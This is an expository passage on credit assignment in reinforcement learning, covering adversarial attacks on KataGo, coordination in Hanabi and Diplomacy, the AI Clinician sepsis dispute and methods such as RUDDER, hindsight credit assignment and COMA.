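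The first successful adversary exploited a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count stones on the board even if they have no real chance of survival. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

They repeated the training against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The new adversary beat KataGo in ordinary play, with or without the protection. These are its results against the unprotected version:

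| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

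This is a problem for the idea that cycles stop mattering at high skill. The spinning-top hypothesis may still hold, because it compares whole groups of strategies and allows a weak strategy to beat a particular strong one. But a program high on the spinning top can still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

### How the cyclic attack works

To capture a group of connected stones, a player must occupy every empty point next to it. The adversary wins by capturing one very large group:

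1. It places a small group of stones in KataGo's area of the board, where they appear to be dead.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while its own stones remain inside.
4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary began its inner group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most lost games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

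David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network has trouble judging whether ring-shaped groups are safe. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two to break a ring without affecting who was winning or which move was best. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo would have had few chances to learn about them from games against itself.

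People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since beaten several more programs with the same attack.

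### Can more search or training close the gap?

More search corrects some of KataGo's losing moves, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after a billion. Even 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

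From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it against the attack by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new attacks.

The researchers tested two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turns for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

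| Defended program | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
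| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from taking stones back.

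The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against but still lost to slightly different rings. To a human player, these rings look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against. The newly trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

The results against the vision transformer suggest that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely explanation, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They haven't tested this directly by training an equally strong Go program with a different method, such as league training or DeepNash's method.

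More training could still work. Defending against a known attack takes little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A large enough collection of attacks might cover all the important variations. But training hadn't achieved this for the networks tested up to May 2024, even though Go is well suited to self-play.

### Hanabi: agreeing on what a hint means

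The rules of a game determine who wins, but not the conventions that other players follow. This matters little in chess, because a strong move remains strong whatever conventions the opponent follows. In a cooperative game, however, a move's value can depend entirely on whether a partner understands it.

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build stacks of coloured cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and can give only limited hints about colours and numbers. Experienced players use these hints to communicate more than the literal meaning. For example, telling a partner which card is red might also mean "play this card now".

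Self-play can invent such conventions, but many are arbitrary. One program may learn that a hint about red means "play" and another that it means "discard". Either convention works equally well if everyone follows it, so training for a high score doesn't steer a program toward the one its future partner will use. If two separately trained programs each made ten such choices at random between two equally good options, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

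Hengyuan Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Their self-play programs scored close to the maximum of 25 points when paired with their own copies, but averaged only a few points when paired with programs from separate training runs of the same method.

One solution is to shuffle the names of the colours differently for each partner during training. A convention based on red then stops working, because the partner may see the same cards as blue. The programs have to rely on conventions that don't depend on such labels, and these are more likely to be the same in every training run. The method works only for symmetries the designers can identify, and a convention without arbitrary labels may still differ from the one people use.

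Sokota and colleagues also applied the Ataraxos method to Hanabi and set new records for two to five players. These records show how well a team can play when its members train together, but not how well those members would play with strangers.

### Diplomacy: joining a game with human players

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and try to take over most of the map. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often one belonging to another player, so a player who can't cooperate is unlikely to win.

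Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). "No-press" means players can't send messages and have to communicate through their moves. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA reached superhuman strength. In the full game, its way of playing was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and it did poorly among them.

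The same general approach worked with two players and failed with seven. In the two-player game, an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. The full game seems to have several equilibria, in which players have different expectations about whom to support and when to retaliate. DORA had learned one that worked when every player was a copy of DORA. The test used programs that imitated people, so it is indirect evidence of how DORA would have done among human players.

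Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with *human-regularised* training. They first trained a network to predict human moves, then had the program improve by self-play while paying a penalty for departing from those predictions. For a given choice, the policy that best balances value against the penalty is:

π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B has a slightly higher value, 0.52 compared with 0.50. With λ = 0.1, the program still chooses A about 88% of the time. With λ = 0.01, this falls to about 55%, and with a much smaller λ the program almost always chooses B.

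The program can therefore improve on human play where the gain is large, and otherwise plays as other players expect. AlphaStar's penalty for deviating from its imitation policy worked similarly, although its main purpose was to preserve useful strategies.

Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Human data helped because Diplomacy has several workable conventions, and a program can't calculate from the rules which ones its human players have adopted. AlphaGo Zero could do without human data because the rules of Go were enough to find strong moves.

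## Why is credit harder to assign outside games?

Outside games, a result often arrives weeks after the decisions that led to it, and it depends on luck and on factors nobody recorded. The learner usually can't go back and try a different action. Some of these difficulties only slow learning, but others can make it impossible to tell which action deserves the credit, however many records there are.

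In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argued that reinforcement learning had spread slowly to real systems because researchers relied on assumptions that rarely hold there. They listed nine obstacles: learning from fixed logs of someone else's decisions, few samples, very large numbers of states and actions, safety limits, hidden or changing conditions, unclear goals, the need to explain decisions, the need to make them in real time, and delays. Not all of these concern credit, since a system that has learned the right policy may still be too slow or too hard to explain. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built the obstacles into simulated control tasks and studied how each one affected leading algorithms.

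### Taking away what games provide

Credit is harder to assign when results are delayed. A recommender system chooses which films or products a service shows its users, and it may take weeks to find out whether a recommendation was good. Suppose a streaming service judges its recommendations by whether users renew at the end of the month. By then each user has seen hundreds of recommendations, and the service must divide the credit for the renewal among them. It also has only twelve chances a year to change its policy and see the full result, however many users it has.

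Credit is harder to assign when either success or failure is rare. If a robot has to complete 500 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error in about one attempt in 150. Nearly all its attempts fail, so a typical result carries little information. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) notes that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which wear out hardware and can be unsafe. At one attempt per minute, a million attempts would take nearly two years. In a well-run system, by contrast, safety violations hardly ever appear in the logs, so a program that learns from those logs has little evidence about what causes them.

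Luck can earn an action credit it doesn't deserve. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a small task in which the agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the first branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the second, a coin toss decides, whatever the last action is. If the agent chooses at random and earns 1, REINFORCE with an accurate baseline of 0.5 gives the last action +0.5 on either branch. The last action's true advantage is +0.5 on the first branch and 0 on the second, but the agent can learn this only by averaging many attempts. Backgammon also involves luck, but TD-Gammon could play out the same position thousands of times with different dice.

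**Hidden state.** Real systems rarely have sensors for everything that matters, such as wear in a robot's joints or build-up in a pipe. A program might speed up a pump while a clog is reducing the flow, and wrongly learn that higher speed reduces flow. Poker also has hidden information, but every hand an opponent could hold is known from the rules. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden factors in a factory or a hospital.

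**Real situations can't be replayed.** A doctor can't return a patient to last night's condition and give less fluid to see whether the outcome changes. A simulator would help, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that some systems, such as data centre cooling plants, are too complex to simulate properly.

Credit is harder to assign when several people contribute to a result. If ten people each make 20 decisions, the credit has to be divided among 200 decisions. A learner that controls only some of the decisions can also misjudge its own. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on hospital records to decide only when to intubate patients (put in a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients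 who needed more care and had no other treatment to choose. The overuse disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and drugs.

Conditions may change before the learner has enough evidence to tell which action is better. Suppose a shop is comparing two offers and needs 20,000 trials of each, as in the earlier example of two similar moves. If it tries each offer on 100 customers a day, the comparison will take 200 days. If one offer works better in winter and the other in summer, their averages may come out the same. When several learners train together, each also changes the conditions the others face.

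### How noise grows with length

A simple example shows the effect of length alone. An agent makes T decisions between left and right, and a single weight sets its chance of going right each time. That chance starts at 50%. Only one decision affects the reward, which is +1 for right and −1 for left. The agent doesn't know which decision this is, so it uses REINFORCE, without a baseline, to credit all T decisions with the result.

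Each decision pushes the weight up by 1 if the agent went right and down by 1 if it went left, and the algorithm multiplies the sum of these pushes by the result. For the decision that matters, the push and the result always have the same sign, so their product is always +1. For every other decision, the product is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

update from one episode = 1 + (T − 1 random terms, each +1 or −1)

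The 1 is the useful signal. The random terms average zero, but they are independent, so their variances add up to T − 1. Averaging over N episodes divides this variance by N. For the signal to be twice its standard error, the agent needs N = 4(T − 1) episodes:

| Decisions per episode | Standard deviation of one update | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 36 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3,996 |

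The same reasoning applies to larger policies. ∇ log π averages zero at every step, whatever happened before, so the terms from different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. The number of episodes needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to T if the steps involve similar amounts of randomness, the spread of results doesn't depend on episode length, and the useful signal stays the same size.

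The estimate is too pessimistic when the agent can learn the same thing from many decisions. If the agent received +1 for every right turn and −1 for every left turn, the signal would grow as fast as the standard deviation, and fewer than eight episodes would be enough, however long the episodes were. The estimate is also too pessimistic when many decisions are nearly automatic, because these add little noise. A choice the policy makes 99% of the time adds only about 4% as much variance as an evenly split one, so 1,000 such choices add about as much as 40 evenly split ones.

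An estimate of how many attempts a robot needs is far too optimistic if it ignores that longer tasks can be harder to complete. A robot with 99% accuracy per step finishes 37% of its 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of its 500-step tasks, so the number of attempts it needs for each success grows exponentially with task length.

### Credit as a causal question

More data can overcome noise but can't correct a comparison between the wrong groups. In hospital records, patients who receive the most aggressive treatment die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest. A program that ignored how ill the patients were might conclude that the treatment killed them.

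Credit therefore has to measure cause and effect. Li and colleagues argue that the credit for an action should reflect its causal effect on the total reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, defines this effect as a contrast between two actions:

credit for *a* = average result after *a* − average result after an alternative *a′*

Both averages must start from the same state and assume the same policy and the same kinds of chance afterwards. Credit also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. In chess, a mediocre move deserves credit compared with a blunder and blame compared with the best move available.

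Zhang proves that records may not reveal even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. The proof uses a hidden factor Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. As an illustration, suppose a doctor chooses between drug 0 and drug 1 according to a symptom that she notices but never writes down, and every patient recovers. At least two different worlds would produce these records:

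| Hidden factor | Drug the doctor gives | First world: drug 0 | First world: drug 1 | Second world: drug 0 | Second world: drug 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | recovers | recovers | recovers | fails |
| Z = 1 | 1 | fails | recovers | recovers | recovers |

In the first world, choosing drug 1 over drug 0 makes no difference to patients with Z = 0 and saves those with Z = 1, so its average effect is (0 + 1) / 2 = +1/2. In the second world, it harms patients with Z = 0 and makes no difference to the others, so its average effect is (−1 + 0) / 2 = −1/2. A hospital that gave everyone drug 1 would cure all its patients in the first world but only half of them in the second. Yet in both worlds, the existing records list half the patients on each drug and all of them as recovered, so more records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two worlds.

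One way to settle the question is to restore the state from just before the decision, with Z unchanged, and try both actions, as a Go program's search does with a board position. The other way is to randomise. If the doctor chose by tossing a coin, half the patients on one of the drugs would fail to recover. With ten patients on each drug, the chance of seeing no failures would be 1 in 1,024.

Zhang gives two conditions for drawing causal conclusions from records. Among patients in the same recorded state, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would respond (*exchangeability*), and each treatment must have some chance of being used (*positivity*). In this example, recording Z would meet the first condition but not the second, because no patient with Z = 0 ever received drug 1.

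### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It has become a test case for learning from records. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. They adjust both repeatedly but may not know for days whether the patient will survive. These treatments affect survival on average, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes their influence on an individual patient's outcome as "largely unknowable".

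The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states at each step. The program could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The program estimated from the records how each treatment changed a patient's state, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

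The researchers tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had used them 17% of the time. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones.

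The program didn't treat any patients, so both findings depend on how well records can predict the results of decisions that doctors didn't make.

### Estimating a policy's value from records

The estimated value came from *importance sampling*, a method that gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles the new policy. The weight of a patient's history is a product over all its steps:

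weight = Π [π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)]

If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, one different decision by the doctors makes the product zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps. Over 13 steps, the average length of a stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, they would agree with it at every step for about one patient in 770.

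Gottesman and colleagues examined this problem a few months before the AI Clinician was published, using a similar policy and an overlapping set of records. Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a history that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. In general, the number of matching histories falls exponentially with length, so the problem worsens much faster than in the left-or-right example, where the growth was proportional.

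The patients whose treatment matched the policy being scored can also be unusually healthy. One version of the method rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. Its score came only from patients who had received neither treatment, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. Because there were almost no records of what happened without treatment, the program rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known poor results. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the same general tension between imitating doctors, which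 ignores outcomes, and maximising estimated value, which leads towards treatments that nobody can check against the records.

The link between matching doses and survival is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are close to a low recommendation tend to be healthier to begin with.

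How researchers summarise a patient's condition also affects which treatments are recommended. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician, partly because a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the comparison was misleading, because the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain their own result, since the AI Clinician prescribed more vasopressors than doctors did.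 This is good evidence that the program hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but the patients who matched its policy may still have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Komorowski and colleagues also limited the program to treatments that doctors used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched its recommendation. This avoids the most speculative advice, but if doctors choose a recommended treatment only 5% of the time, their decisions will still rarely match the program's over many steps. The researchers also checked their model by simulating the doctors' policy, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The model can therefore reproduce what happened under the doctors' decisions, but predicting what would have happened under different ones is harder.

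The two groups also discussed whether to use faster feedback, such as rewarding treatments that quickly restore blood pressure. This would shorten the delay and make credit easier to assign, but the reward would then be only a proxy for survival. Komorowski and colleagues preferred to reward survival because, in earlier trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements had sometimes worsened long-term survival.

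They described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for prospective testing. A simulated experiment shows why such testing matters. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag estimated a policy's value using records from a simple sepsis simulator, then ran the policy in the simulator. The estimates were favourable, but the policy performed poorly. The error was visible only because the policy could be run in the simulator, and hospitals have no equivalent.

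### Tests with doctors and patients

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis system, which recommends treatments by comparing each patient with similar past ones. Using importance sampling on records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that its policy scored 2.97 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But for patients whose reasonable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors'. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the difference between these patients and the others was statistically significant.

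The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, with randomly assigned forms of advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. A high average score on records had therefore given little indication of how good the advice would be in hard cases. The experiment judged treatments by expert opinion, so it can't show what would have happened to the patients.

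Randomised trials can directly measure a treatment's effect on outcomes. The OVISS reinforcement learning study examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy would start vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37. *ABC'S of AI* urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than randomised trials of such drugs would suggest. In those trials, the risk of death was 0.95 times the risk without the drugs, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with no benefit.

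*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial in 13 hospitals that bears on the same question. It randomly assigns hospitals to periods in which the recommended threshold for starting vasopressin is either low or high, equivalent to norepinephrine doses of 0.1 and 0.4, and compares deaths within 28 days. Because chance determines which threshold applies, the trial can estimate the effect of recommending an earlier start without a record of every reason a doctor might have for waiting. It doesn't test the program's own policy.

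## Which methods trace results over long delays and among many agents?

Several methods trace a result back over a long delay by learning which earlier events it depended on, without assuming that the latest actions mattered most. They work well on small tasks designed to require them, but have brought only modest gains on broader benchmarks. For teams, related methods estimate what the result would have been without one member's contribution. OpenAI's Dota 2 program used standard advantage estimates, frequent extra rewards and an enormous number of games instead of any of these methods.

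### The key and the door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simple task. An agent starts in a room with a key and earns nothing for picking it up. It then collects apples, which earn points whether or not it has the key. Finally, it reaches a door, which it can open for a reward only if it took the key.

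Heavy discounting makes the key nearly worthless. If the apples take 30 seconds at 15 steps per second, the door is 450 steps away from the key. With γ = 0.96, a reward of 10 at the door is worth about 0.0000001 at the key. With γ = 0.998, it is worth about 4, but the agent then also counts the apples, and their number varies by chance. Hung and colleagues show that once this variation is large, the learning signal's signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the variance of the apple reward. If the standard deviation doubles, the agent therefore needs about four times as many episodes.

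To compare the methods, suppose the agent takes the key in 20% of its episodes and always opens the door when it can. The door pays 10 points and the apples pay 50 on average. The expected return is then 60 with the key, 50 without it and 52 overall, so taking the key has an advantage of +8 and leaving it has one of −2.

### Return redistribution

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict the return of the whole episode after every step. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

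credit(t) = g(t) − g(t−1)

Here g(t) is the prediction after step *t*. In the example, the prediction rises from 52 to 60 when the agent takes the key, so taking the key gets a credit of +8. Opening the door gets no credit because the earlier prediction already accounted for it. After a final correction for any remaining prediction error, the credits add up to the episode's return. RUDDER uses these credits in place of the original rewards, and the optimal policies stay the same.

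The credits resemble temporal-difference errors, but the network learns from finished episodes, with the episode's actual total reward as its target at every step. Information about the door therefore doesn't have to pass back to the key one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

The predictor is an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates during the episode. A network without memory would have to predict the return from each situation alone, and every fluctuation in its predictions would become a false reward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until something happens that is worth storing in memory.

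RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives on three artificial tasks. In one, the best pair of opening moves loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at step 20, while any other opening earns 50 immediately, and later moves have no effect. RUDDER learned the best opening faster than temporal-difference methods and several forms of potential-based shaping, even though the shaping potentials came from RUDDER's own reward redistribution.

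The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The improvement was considerable in four games the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*. They also note that the LSTM takes extra time to train and struggles with very long sequences, and that redistribution can introduce false rewards. In the Atari tests they had to cut the episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

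Later methods simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and another that divides the return evenly among the steps. Like Minsky's millionth share, the even split relies on averaging over many episodes.

### Credit in hindsight

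Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome. They ask how much more likely it is that the agent took a certain action, now that the outcome is known:

ratio = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

π is the policy's usual probability of the action, and h is its probability in episodes that led to the outcome. The agent takes the key 20% of the time, but it took the key in every episode in which it opened the door, so the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Eating an apple doesn't make it any likelier that the agent took the key, so that ratio is 1. The method multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1:

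advantage(a) = immediate gain + average of Σ (ratio − 1) · later reward

The apples add nothing to the estimated advantage of taking the key. The door adds (5 − 1) × 10 = 40 in a fifth of the episodes, or +8 on average. The same episodes also give the advantage of leaving the key. The ratio for leaving it is 0 when the door opens, so the door adds (0 − 1) × 10 = −10 in a fifth of the episodes, or −2 on average. An agent can therefore learn about actions it didn't take, while REINFORCE estimates an action's value only from episodes that contain it.

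A network learns h by ordinary supervised learning, predicting the action from a state and a later outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three tiny tasks. In one, which resembles the key and the door, an early choice decides the final reward, and random rewards come in between. The version that uses later states as outcomes handled the noise best. A version that uses the total return did no better than a standard policy gradient, because it first had to learn the distribution of the noise.

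They left larger tasks to future work, and these proved difficult. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) asked how to learn the hindsight probabilities from limited data in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also treats the ratio as hard to estimate. When an action is rare, a small error in h causes a large error in the ratio: if the agent takes the key once in 1,000 episodes, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 10.

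Using states as outcomes can also bring back the noise that the method was meant to remove. Suppose the state shows whether the agent is carrying the key. Eating an apple with the key then has a ratio of 5 for taking the key, and eating one without it has a ratio of 0. Apples worth 50 points therefore add 200 to the credit for taking the key in some episodes and subtract 50 in the others. These amounts still average to zero, but they make the credit vary between episodes.

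In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues corrected this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* with a method called COCOA. It calculates the ratio for the reward itself, or for a learned description of the rewarding object, and ignores the rest of the state. An apple then has a ratio of 1, regardless of the rest of the state. On small tasks where they could calculate the exact gradient, Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA's estimates had less bias and variance than the original method's.

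### Separating skill from luck

A different way to remove the noise is to use a better baseline. The usual baseline is the expected return from the current state, which doesn't include any later luck. Mesnard and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, let the baseline use what happened afterwards, provided that this information is unrelated to the action. In the example, it can include the apples:

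| Took the key | Apples | Door | Return | Return − 52 | Return − (apples + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 10 | 85 | +33 | +8 |
| Yes | 25 | 10 | 35 | −17 | +8 |
| No | 75 | 0 | 75 | +23 | −2 |
| No | 25 | 0 | 25 | −27 | −2 |

The ordinary baseline penalizes the agent for taking the key in an episode with few apples, while the hindsight baseline gives the correct advantage in every episode.

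The condition matters because a baseline that included the door's opening would subtract the 10 points as well and leave no credit for the key. An agent doesn't know in advance which later events its action affected, so it has to learn a summary of the future that includes the luck but no information about the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the summary meets this condition, and report better learning on tasks with outside noise, long delays and several interleaved problems.

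In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to edit the episode the agent has just experienced. The model keeps the chance events and changes the action. For example, it might predict that the agent would have found the same 75 points of apples without the key. The predicted return serves as the baseline. Kim and colleagues argue that such edits can be easier to learn than a full simulation, because the model doesn't have to predict the apples. They found better policies when the effects of actions were more predictable than the rest of the environment.

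Data from the environment often can't determine what would have happened in one particular episode. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't bias training, since any account of the chance events that fits the environment's probabilities gives the right gradient on average. Training a policy in a simulator requires only correct averages, whereas explaining a single patient's death would require the correct account.

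### Carrying value back through memory

*Temporal value transport*, the method that Hung and colleagues proposed, relies on what the agent remembers. Their agent stores a summary of every moment and looks up old ones when it needs them to predict reward. At the door, it can predict the reward only by recalling whether it took the key. When the agent recalls a memory strongly enough, the method adds the value predicted at the door to the reward at the remembered moment:

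return at the key = reward + γ · (value one step later) + α · (value at the door)

With α = 0.9 and a door worth 10 points, the agent gets about 9 extra points for the key. The apples in between don't affect this bonus, so the agent can use a short horizon and still learn about the distant door.

This agent learned to take the key reliably, while the others in the main comparison did not. At the key, the variance of its learning target was nearly 100 times lower than that of the undiscounted return. Agents with an ordinary LSTM and no discounting could also learn the task, but only when the apple rewards varied little. In a harder version, the agent had to fetch a key, use it after an apple phase to open a door and see a coloured square, and then pick the matching square after a second apple phase. Only the agent with value transport solved this version reliably.

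Value transport assumes that if a memory helps predict a reward, the action taken at the remembered moment helped cause that reward. This can mislead an agent. If valuable doors are more common on dark days, for example, the agent might recall the colour of the sky to predict reward, and then reinforce whatever it was doing when it looked up. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic and warn that false links can bias the agent. On tasks that didn't need long-term credit assignment, the agent with value transport generally performed as well as the same agent without it, but did slightly worse on one task.

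### Dividing credit within a team

When several agents share one reward, each agent's learning signal includes the luck and mistakes of all the others. A *difference reward* removes much of this by comparing the team's result with the result if agent *i* had been absent or had done some default action:

D(i) = G(everyone) − G(everyone except *i*)

The second term works like a baseline. It doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same form for teams of language models.

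The difficulty is to find the second term, since the team played only once. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates it with a *critic*, a network that sees the whole situation and every agent's action during training. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over the agent's own alternatives:

advantage(i) = Q(all actions) − Σ π(a′) · Q(all actions, with *i* choosing a′)

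Suppose an agent holds a door open for a teammate, and the critic values their joint action at 10. The agent's policy holds the door 60% of the time and wanders off 40% of the time, which would reduce the value to 5. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so COMA gives holding the door a credit of 10 − 8 = +2. In its original tests on small StarCraft battles, COMA did better than the other actor-critic methods. But its credit estimates depend on the accuracy of the critic, which must judge combinations of actions that the team has rarely or never tried.

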